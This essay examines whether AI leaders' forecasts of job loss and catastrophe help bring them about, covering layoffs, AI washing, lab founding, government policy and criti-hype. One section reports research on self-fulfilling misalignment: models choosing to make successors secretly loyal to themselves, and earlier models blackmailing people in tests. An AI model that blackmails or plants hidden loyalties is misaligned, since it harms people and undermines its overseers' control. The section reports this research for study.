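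The comparison would miss general pessimism that made employers hire less in every occupation, and an average can hide effects on young workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found employment fell by up to 13% among early- and mid-career workers in the occupations where AI can fully automate the most tasks. Some of those employers may have stopped needing junior staff, while others may only have expected to stop needing them, and payroll records would look the same in both cases.

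Employers' regret is a better clue to why they cut jobs. An employer who cuts staff because AI is already doing their work has little reason to want them back, but one who cuts staff because of a forecast may find that the AI falls short. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expected companies to reverse half of those layoffs quietly, often offshore or at lower wages. *The AI boomerang effect* (TechSpot, 2026) reports a lower figure from some studies, in which about a third of companies that had tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. These figures suggest that many employers cut more jobs than the technology justified, but they don't show who persuaded them to. Reversing a layoff also doesn't fully make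 up for the original workers' losses if the new job is in another country or pays less.

Cutting jobs early may even slow automation. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) argued that layoffs made in the name of AI sour the remaining staff on it. The researcher's team analysed millions of employees' reviews of their jobs along with companies' financial results, and found that employees' attitude to AI was one of the strongest predictors of whether a firm became more productive by using it. If the researcher is right, an employer who lays people off because of a forecast makes AI less likely to do their work well.

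### Do investors reward the cuts?

Block's shares rose by as much as 25% after the announcement, according to Axios. They had fallen by more than 16% over the previous year and 76% over five years, so a chief executive whose company's shares had fallen in the same way might well have concluded that a similar announcement would raise their price.

Investors used to welcome layoffs that a company presented as strategic restructuring, and to sell shares when the cause was falling sales. But late in 2025, Goldman Sachs's analysts found that shares fell by an average of 2% after layoffs that companies attributed to benign causes such as automation (Fortune, 2025). Perhaps investors no longer believed these explanations.

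CNBC followed 23 large American companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, and those 13 were down about 25% on average, according to Briefs. This is limited evidence that the layoffs lowered share prices. A fair coin would land tails at least 13 times in 23 tosses about a third of the time, although one would expect most shares to have risen in a market at record highs. Some of the announcements were also months old. Salesforce had made its cuts in September 2025, and many other things can affect a share price over eight months.

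Executives may still feel pressure from investors to cut jobs, because they act on the reward they hope for and a jump in share price like Block's is easy to remember. But it is doubtful that markets reliably reward companies for cutting jobs and citing AI as the reason.

### AI as an excuse

Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks that many executives who blame AI for layoffs are making excuses. Connecting AI to job loss is "just too lazy", he told an interviewer, according to CTV News. He asked how companies could have been laying people off because of AI two years earlier if AI had become useful only in the past six months. He thought the executives wanted to sound smart, and said "we're scaring people and that's irresponsible".

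Huang's point about timing is a good argument that AI had not replaced those workers, but it doesn't rule out that their employers were acting on a forecast. A company can cut staff because someone has told it that the technology is coming, even if the technology won't work for another two years.

His other suggestion, that the explanation was false, is more damaging to the idea of a self-fulfilling forecast. AI washing of layoffs means attributing job cuts to AI when the main cause is something else. Sam Altman has confirmed that some companies do this, according to a May 2026 headline listed in the OECD's *AI Leaders Warn of Potential Mass Job Displacement Due to Automation* (2026). Hartley and colleagues note that Amazon is among the companies that have cited AI for large layoffs since 2025. Yet Fortune (2026) attributed 14,000 cuts that Amazon made in early 2026 to trimming corporate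 bloat.

Suppose a company that hired too many people during a boom lays off 1,000 of them and says that AI can do their work. Counts of AI layoffs rise by 1,000. The company would have made the same cuts if nobody had forecast displacement, though it would have had a less flattering explanation. Believers in the forecast are therefore wrong to see the layoffs as early confirmation, and critics are wrong to see them as damage the forecast caused. This is only a guess, but the flattering explanation might tempt an executive to cut more jobs, and rivals who believe it might copy the cuts, so AI washing could itself cause some job losses.

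The best-known count of AI layoffs includes only cuts that companies publicly attributed to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026. AI washing inflates this total, but it also omits hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies, which are probably the most likely responses to a forecast. The count averages about 5,000 jobs a month, while Goldman's separate model, which doesn't depend on announcements, put AI's net drag in the affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026.

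A monthly tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas shows how much employers' stated reasons for job cuts can vary. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. A decline in AI's ability to do office work does not explain the drop. A few very large announcements could account for part of it, but it also looks as if employers became less inclined to cite AI as a reason.

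In a recession, the opposite error could occur. Companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Goldman research reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If they do so again, they may blame weak demand for cuts they had long intended to make because of AI. An employer who believed a forecast in 2025 might not act on it until 2028, when it would be very hard to trace the decision to the forecast.

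Some layoffs are related to AI even though AI doesn't take over the work. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm, whom Lichtenberg quotes, said in April 2026 that the money for people's jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing their work. A company that fires people to pay for chips and data centres is betting on what AI will do later. The same spending also creates construction jobs. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the usual trend. If forecasts of powerful AI encourage such spending, a fair account of their effect on employment has to include these jobs, at least until the data centres are finished.

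### Students

Yann LeCun objects that the warnings hurt young people even if no employer listens. He called them "extremely destructive" in an Axios interview (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). He said a small proportion of high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and then cause human extinction. He urged them to go to college anyway and study what they enjoy, and to listen to economists instead of chief executives with products to sell.

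There is little evidence for or against his claim. Angelo wrote that no research showed how the warnings affect high-school students. In a Gallup poll, 31% of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI's development, up from 22% a year earlier, but they may have had reasons other than jobs. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more relevant. It found that 23 of 28 computer science students rated their stress about their careers because of AI at 4 or more out of 7. However, the sample is tiny and includes only people who chose the field and stayed in it, so it would miss any students whom the warnings had put off.

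If college enrolment in computer science fell, the figures alone would not show whether students were heeding Amodei or had noticed that older friends couldn't find work. A fair test would have to compare students who had heard the forecasts with similar students who hadn't.

LeCun's charge also depends on whether the forecast is right. A student who gives up accountancy because of the warning loses a career if the alarm is false, but benefits if the profession really does collapse. LeCun believes that AI is no different in kind from earlier technologies, so he considers the alarm false. Someone who agrees with Amodei about jobs should expect the warning to frighten some students and think it worth giving anyway, but would still have reason to care how it reaches a sixteen-year-old.

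When students stay away from an occupation, the number of jobs in it won't necessarily fall. With fewer applicants, employers may have to pay juniors more and may be slower to dismiss those they have, as the German tax firms perhaps were. The shortage may instead push employers to automate sooner, and only then would it help the forecast come true.

### Anxious households

In a survey of about 25,100 people over six rounds, Hartley and colleagues found that American workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average. They asked all respondents this question only in the last round, in March 2026. *What is Work For?*, an October 2026 paper, reports that 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier research cited by Hartley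 and colleagues shows that workers change their spending when they fear a layoff, even if none follows. If enough of them spend less, other employers lose customers and may cut staff.

Evidence that the forecasts cause the fear is missing. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment on 2,440 American adults, according to ScienceBlog. One group read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026. Other groups read 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. Most people did not change their minds about when automation would affect them. Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn" in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

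Workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI seems to come more from using it than from reading forecasts. Those who use AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25%, compared with 18% for those who don't. Each extra ten hours of use a week is associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people in similar occupations. People who use AI for programming or mathematics tend to be more afraid than people who use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues infer that workers learn what AI can do by watching it do part of their job. But heavy users may also read more news about AI, so forecasts could still explain some of the difference. Reading one short text in an experiment is also quite different from seeing headlines for two years.

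Even if people believe a forecast of job loss, they might not spend less. Amodei's 2025 scenario combined mass unemployment with an economic boom, and people who expect the boom and expect to keep their own jobs may feel richer and spend more.

### Can the warning save jobs?

A displacement forecast could also reduce the job loss it predicts, if people respond by making workers harder to replace. The best evidence is on training. In the German experiment, the estimates raised the share of firms planning further training from 76% to about 81%. Brüll and colleagues also cite two experiments on workers. Lergetporer and colleagues found that information about automation made people more willing to train, by around 5 points among those in highly automatable occupations. Golin and Rauh found that such information had limited effects on plans to retrain but increased support for redistribution.

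These are intentions, and the training may not save anyone's job. Amodei himself argues that AI is improving faster than people can retrain. German tax firms expected to need people who could write instructions for AI systems and work with legal software. Learning those skills may be sensible preparation, or AI may automate those tasks next.

Workers can also respond to a forecast by leaving their occupation early. German tax advisers who saw the estimates thought they were more likely to change occupation. A common move for them is to qualify as an auditor, but this may hardly make them safer. The institute estimated that 57% of an auditor's core tasks could be automated, compared with 62% of a tax adviser's.

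Governments could do more than individuals, for example by taxing AI and paying for wages or training. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action. That demand already exists, so a developer's forecast isn't needed to create it, and Menon and Zhang's forecasts didn't change most people's views on policy. A legislator who hears the same warning from the head of an AI company may respond more than a survey respondent does, but these experiments did not test legislators.

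The warnings could lead employers to protect junior posts, since a firm that trains no juniors will eventually run short of experienced staff. There is little sign that this has happened. In Oliver Wyman Forum's survey, a third of chief executives were shifting towards mid-level roles. Each firm can hope to hire experienced people whom its rivals have trained, and hearing that entry-level jobs may disappear everywhere gives it no reason to pay for training juniors when others do not.

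## Do warnings of catastrophe make catastrophe more or less likely?

A forecast of job loss can come true through employers' decisions, but a forecast of catastrophe mainly affects rival developers, governments and AI models. Rival developers and governments may conclude that they should be the first to have any technology powerful enough to end the world. Governments may also respond with tests and laws. AI models learn from published text, including forecasts that AI will misbehave, so a model could in principle learn bad behaviour from a warning about it. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the evidence can only be about steps that would make one more or less likely.

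### Founders who believed the warnings

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and OpenAI launched that December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

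Altman made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence that same year, but he planned safeguards rather than deciding to leave superhuman AI alone. Emails that OpenAI has published describe one of these, a proposed bylaw that would have required the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI's founders seem to have worried most about who would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any mental task a person can. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By 2017 two co-founders had a similar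 fear about Musk. They told him he might end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

Later companies have similar histories. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), they justified the move with ideas about how to keep an AI's goals in line with human values. In early 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause their largest projects for six months. Four months later, he announced xAI. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) described the two men as competing to build superintelligence while agreeing that it could wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues report that Musk joined the race because he believed it would go ahead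 without him.

People who fear AI but believe that nobody can stop it may see founding an AI company as a duty. Suppose a founder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if existing companies build powerful AI first, but only 10% if a new, more careful company does. If the new company has a one in four chance of being first, founding it cuts the overall risk from 30% to 25%. But competition may make the existing companies hurry. If that raises the risk from their AI to 40%, the overall risk rises to 32.5%. With these invented numbers, the new company lowers the overall risk only if it raises the risk from its rivals' AI by less than about seven percentage points. The emails contain a lot about beating DeepMind but hardly anything about how DeepMind would respond to a competitor.

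Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, with helping to start the AI race. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), by the philosopher Émile Torres, quotes the remark and says that Altman was partly trolling Yudkowsky, but agrees with Altman about Yudkowsky's influence.

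It is less clear that Yudkowsky's warnings drew people in. According to Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Yudkowsky at first advocated speeding up "the singularity", the moment when AI starts to redesign itself. He also co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on both the promise and the danger of AGI. Torres recounts that Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010, followed the investor Peter Thiel home and asked for money, and that Thiel offered $1.85 million to start DeepMind. A conference on the promise of AGI alone might have led to the same introduction. Yudkowsky also had no AI product, so his influence is only indirect evidence about forecasts from developers.

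### Would the race have happened anyway?

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI might have started much later. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told Bloomberg that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that OpenAI came very close to not starting and that the decision was "kind of coin flippy" throughout 2015. If the decision was that close, almost any influence on the founders could have tipped it, including the warnings they had read.

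On the other hand, companies whose leaders dismissed the danger were already investing heavily. Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. That February, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman reported that Facebook was paying one OpenAI recruit $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. A few months earlier, Musk had advised against announcing $100 million in funding because it would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In 2017, Google researchers working on machine translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

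Torres argues that without the people who warned about AGI there would probably be no race to build it now. That seems too strong, given how useful and profitable language models have turned out to be. More plausibly, the warnings started the race some years earlier and helped determine who would lead it. Whether this was bad depends partly on whether founders who fear AI run more cautious companies than founders who don't.

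The history is also a poor guide to what another warning would do today. Altman and Musk encountered the argument when few people in business took AGI seriously, so it could change their plans. Amodei's rivals in 2026 don't need his forecasts to learn that AI is valuable, because customers already pay for it. Most of the damage that warnings could do by advertising AI's power to companies has probably already happened.

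### Governments in the race

Warnings may still alert governments to AI's importance. Landau-Taylor argues that a US government convinced that AI is the key to humanity's future will fund it for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He says the government has funded every powerful new technology whose importance it recognised in the past hundred years this way. He also says he raised a version of this problem in 2013 with two leaders of the movement to publicise AI's danger. He writes that both accepted their campaign might well speed up AI, and neither argued that its benefits would outweigh that effect.

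Biological weapons only partly fit his rule. The United States developed them for decades, but President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and an international treaty banned them three years later. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. A government can therefore decide that a weapon is too dangerous to keep, though its rival may not follow. Nixon's advisers also doubted that biological weapons were much use to a country that had nuclear weapons, whereas few people expect powerful AI to be useless to an army.

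Amodei's case for limiting China's access to AI relies on claims about how powerful it will be. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, because a lead would protect democracies against an AI-powered dictatorship. He also hopes that other countries would gradually accept the coalition's rules in order to join it. But the comparison also gives Chinese officials a strong reason to hurry, and American officials a reason to refuse any slowdown that China doesn't match. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

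Amodei makes two claims that give governments different reasons to act. The first is that AI may escape its builder's control, which gives even a ruthless government reason to be careful and to want its rivals to be careful. The second is that AI will let whoever builds it first dominate everyone else, which gives a government reason to build it quickly and in secret. Developers often make both claims in the same essay, and a reader can accept the second while ignoring the first. Little public evidence shows which claim has had more influence on policy in Washington or Beijing.

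### Officials who listened and officials who didn't

The clearest cases of officials acting on developers' warnings are from 2023. In May, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office said they had discussed existential threats, among other risks. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to the European Parliament, attributing it to AI developers as well as academics, and called for an expert panel on AI like the United Nations' panel on climate change. Sunak quoted the same sentence in an October speech, in which he also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet.

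These officials had other reasons to act. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and many signers of the statement were academics with nothing to sell. The European Union had proposed its AI law in 2021, well before the statement. Still, politicians who want to justify spending on an unfamiliar danger can effectively quote the makers of the technology, because listeners don't expect companies to criticize their own products.

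American officials have been harder to persuade, and two have treated developers' warnings as a reason to doubt the policies that went with them. Altman asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for a federal agency to license powerful models, but Congress did not create one. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He advised suspicion when large established companies ask for safety regulation, because they may want it to protect them from competition. That October, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for the same purpose.

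Amodei, who has issued many forecasts himself, concedes in a 2026 essay that early warnings achieved little. He writes that when developers could only describe what AI might do later, it was hard to convince most policymakers that anything other than a hands-off approach made sense. He thinks the evidence became undeniable with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking alarmed governments and banks. He describes the Trump administration's later executive order on AI as a step towards a bigger role for government. If he is right, a demonstration persuaded an administration that had dismissed the forecasts. He may be exaggerating the contrast, since officials who had heard about dangerous AI for three years may have found it easier to recognise an example.

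State legislatures acted before the federal government. Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass California's SB 53 in 2025 and supported similar laws in New York and Illinois. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic backed disclosure partly because it did not yet know what form the dangers would take. It had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little. Legislators who believe a vague warning may still write a law against the wrong danger.

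In the same essay, Amodei proposes stronger rules under which outside testers would examine the largest models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Scher and colleagues go much further. They want a halt through an international ban on large training runs, enforced by tracking AI chips, although they accept that the political will for it doesn't exist. The evidence so far is that warnings have contributed to speeches, a testing institute and some disclosure laws. Nobody has shown how much any of these lowers the chance of catastrophe, and a disclosure law lowers it only if someone acts on what the companies disclose.

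### The year-2000 bug

Even if safeguards prevent a disaster, proving it may be impossible. In the 1990s many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control might fail. Governments and companies repaired or replaced their systems, at a commonly estimated cost of $300 billion or more worldwide. When 2000 arrived, there were few serious failures. Many people concluded that the warning had been a hoax, though many of the engineers believed their work had prevented the failures.

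Some countries, including Italy and Russia, started preparing for Y2K late and spent much less, and they had few serious failures too. Merton used this sort of comparison to test a self-fulfilling prophecy, and here it suggests that much of the money was wasted. But the countries that started late may have benefited from the warning even though they mostly ignored it, because they could buy software that American companies had already fixed and learn which repairs were unnecessary. They could also rely on paper records where they had fewer computers.

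The millennium bug was real. An unrepaired hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Engineers could test for the bug before 2000 by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired machine and watching what it did. These tests showed that particular programs would fail, but not whether the failures would spread through an economy.

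There is less evidence for judging warnings about AI than there was for warnings about the Y2K bug. People can test whether a model will write malicious code or deceive its operators, which is roughly equivalent to setting the clock forward on one machine. They can't compare a country that prepared for superintelligence with one that didn't, because a model that escaped control in one country could do harm in all of them. There is also no date after which everyone can agree that the danger has passed.

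### What models learn from text about AI

Language models are first trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes novels about murderous computers, research on how AI might deceive people, and the developers' own forecasts. Some researchers suspect that a model acting as an AI assistant will behave the way the text suggests AIs behave. They call this possible effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing aims that the developers didn't intend.

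*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of whether the writing about AI in a model's training text affects how the model behaves. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned) and each trained on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). The baseline model trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered that text with a list of blocked terms, which removed about 9% of it, including most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. Other AI models wrote these documents, nearly 15 million in all, as news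 articles, research papers, science fiction and other kinds of text.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' stated values or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers used them to test whether a model had learned something more general.

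| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AIs misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on ordinary writing about AI made the models choose the misaligned action 14 to 18 percentage points more often than training on almost none. But adding millions of documents about bad AIs raised the rate by only six points, to 51%, in the situations they covered, and had no effect in others. The 51% is also hard to interpret, since a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. Examples of good AIs had by far the largest effect. Many of them described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it, so models can evidently be trained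 on descriptions of the danger without learning to imitate it.

After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers before releasing it. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained with extra examples of good behaviour. The model pretrained with extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to plenty of bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of it. However, when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived the further training.

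These models are small and much less capable than the best ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The further training also left out methods that leading developers now use, such as rewarding a model for correct solutions to problems. Other work suggests that ordinary further training may leave some problems unfixed. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when it carried out tasks on its own. It also reports Evan Hubinger's concern that the problem may get much worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because people have written far more negatively about those.

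Anthropic came to believe that its model's behaviour in the blackmail test described earlier came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", Euronews (2026) reported. Its researchers pointed to science fiction in particular, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tried to correct such behaviour, training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of AIs behaving admirably helped. Earlier models had blackmailed people in up to 96% of some tests, whereas those since Claude Haiku 4.5 never had, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. This improvement doesn't prove that portrayals of evil AI caused the blackmail,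 because good examples might correct bad behaviour whatever its cause.

None of this research isolates the effect of developers' forecasts. Tice and colleagues removed fiction, research, journalism and forecasts together, so the improvement could have come from removing any of them. Measuring the forecasts' effect would require training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the forecasts, and each model in the study took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. Researchers would also have to decide whether the thousands of articles that repeat and discuss Amodei's 25% figure count as his forecast or as journalism. Developers' own words are a minute fraction of a model's training data, so the difference might be too small to detect. Anthropic's predictions about Claude might influence Claude more than other text does, but nobody has tested this.

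### Comparing the effects

The training experiments are the only evidence here that comes from changing one thing and measuring the result. They also give developers the least reason to withhold forecasts. A developer worried about how its forecasts will affect its models can filter them out of the training data or, better, add examples of AIs behaving well. In the experiments, adding good examples improved the models' behavior far more than bad examples worsened it. Tice and colleagues found that the extra text lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

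The evidence that warnings make companies race consists mostly of founders' statements about their own motives, some from private emails they never expected to publish. These statements are good evidence that fear of AI helped create OpenAI, but weaker evidence that new warnings still make companies hurry. The evidence that warnings help prevent catastrophe consists of public records of officials quoting developers and then setting up institutions, but there is no measure of how much safer anyone is as a result.

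The effect of a forecast that a developer publishes now probably depends mostly on governments, which can respond by regulating AI or by racing to build it. The evidence doesn't settle which response will be stronger. Developers have some influence over this, because they choose whether to warn only that AI may escape everyone's control or also that the first country to build it will rule the others.

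## Are the warnings a form of marketing?

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, complained about critics who believed entrepreneurs' promises that AI, self-driving cars or genetic engineering would soon transform society, but predicted that the transformation would be terrible. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes his remark that they "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". Vinsel called this "criti-hype", or "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He included academics in his complaint, since many had won grants to study one "emerging" technology after another.

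Vinsel was writing about outsiders, but other people soon applied his term, criti-hype, to the companies themselves. He was the guest on VICE's *Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all* (2023), a podcast episode released three weeks after AI executives signed the statement on extinction. VICE introduced it by saying that new technologies could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something". Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Accusing developers of criti-hype takes different evidence from Vinsel's original charge, because it questions their motives, while he had accused critics of being gullible.

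Critics who call the warnings marketing make at least four separate claims. Some say the warnings advertise how powerful AI is. Others say they encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or take attention away from the harm AI already does. A few say the speakers don't believe their own warnings. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and only the last would mean the speakers are lying.

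### Danger as an advertisement

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that companies hoping to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations must seem to have the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the human race. He writes that AI able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings help the sale whether or not the speakers intend this, and that they may also be true.

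Warnings work as advertising only if listeners infer power from danger, want that power, and want it more than they fear accidents, lawsuits and regulation. The inference is reasonable for AI because the skills that would let a model design a virus would also make it a good research assistant, whereas causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette more enjoyable. Warnings about loss of control are less flattering to the product, since a bank, for example, has little use for a model that ignores instructions, however clever it is.

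Forecasts of job loss make much better advertisements. Fast Company's *The hidden logic behind AI CEOs’ job loss warnings* (2026) argues that they reinforce the story that investors and companies tell about an AI-powered economy. An employer who hears that AI will soon do half of its junior office work also learns how much it might save on salaries. Altman often adds that AI will create new jobs, such as managing teams of AI agents, while Amodei is gloomier, but both tell employers that software will do work they now pay people to do.

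AI companies' paid advertisements don't seem to use fear. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials suggest using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If the threat of extinction sold subscriptions, one would expect the commercials to hint at it. But investors may hear a different pitch. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that claims about AGI, including claims that it threatens humanity, keep attracting money because they concern a future too vague and distant for anyone to check. Its evidence, a set of documents and statements by AI leaders, shows what investors heard but not whether it persuaded them to invest.

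In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had increased investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both this growth and the fear of extinction. They did not test this statistically, so their finding means only that nobody had shown a link.

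Anthropic's share sale doesn't settle the question either. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, reports that investors valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion in November 2026, about two months after Amodei warned about AI agents seizing the internet. The shares then fell back from their first-day high. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) observes that the warnings haven't hurt business. They may have attracted investors, been ignored, or put some investors off a company whose products were selling very well anyway. Developers can also raise money without such warnings. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

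Fear of AI has helped an AI developer raise money at least once. Musk helped to finance OpenAI in 2015 partly because AI alarmed him, though he was donating to a non-profit organisation rather than investing. His example shows that a warning can persuade a rich person who shares the fear, but it does not show that a warning persuades pension funds or corporate customers.

Researchers could now measure the effect more directly. Since Anthropic's shares trade publicly, they could check whether the price rises after each warning, relative to the shares of AI companies that issued no warning that day. They could also show corporate buyers the same product description with and without a warning from its maker, and ask what they would pay. Nobody seems to have published either kind of study, so the claim that warnings help sell AI is untested, though it is plausible, especially for forecasts about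 jobs.

### Rules that rivals can't afford

Some critics accuse AI developers of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. They think developers frighten legislators into passing rules that will hurt competitors more than the developers themselves. The charge comes from people who agree on little else. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026), an essay by an opponent of monopolies, presents self-government by AI companies as a more immediate danger than the machines. Wilcox, writing for a conservative outlet, accuses Anthropic of seeking federal restrictions that could disadvantage its competitors and of casting suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a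 "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

Rules can favour large companies. If every new model needed a $5 million safety audit, each audit would cost a start-up 10% of its revenue if it earned $50 million a year, but would cost a company that earned $50 billion only 0.01%. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies, so the strength of the charge depends on the rule. Swoboda and colleagues mention a California bill on catastrophic risk that focused on the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The outside testing that Amodei has proposed would also apply to the largest models, so it would burden Anthropic before it burdened a start-up.

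The charge is stronger when the warnings are about open-weight models. A company that rents out access to its own model would benefit if the government restricted a free alternative, even if the restriction also kept a dangerous tool away from terrorists. Legislators have to find out whether the free model is dangerous, preferably from someone who doesn't sell a competing one, because they can't determine that from the company's motives.

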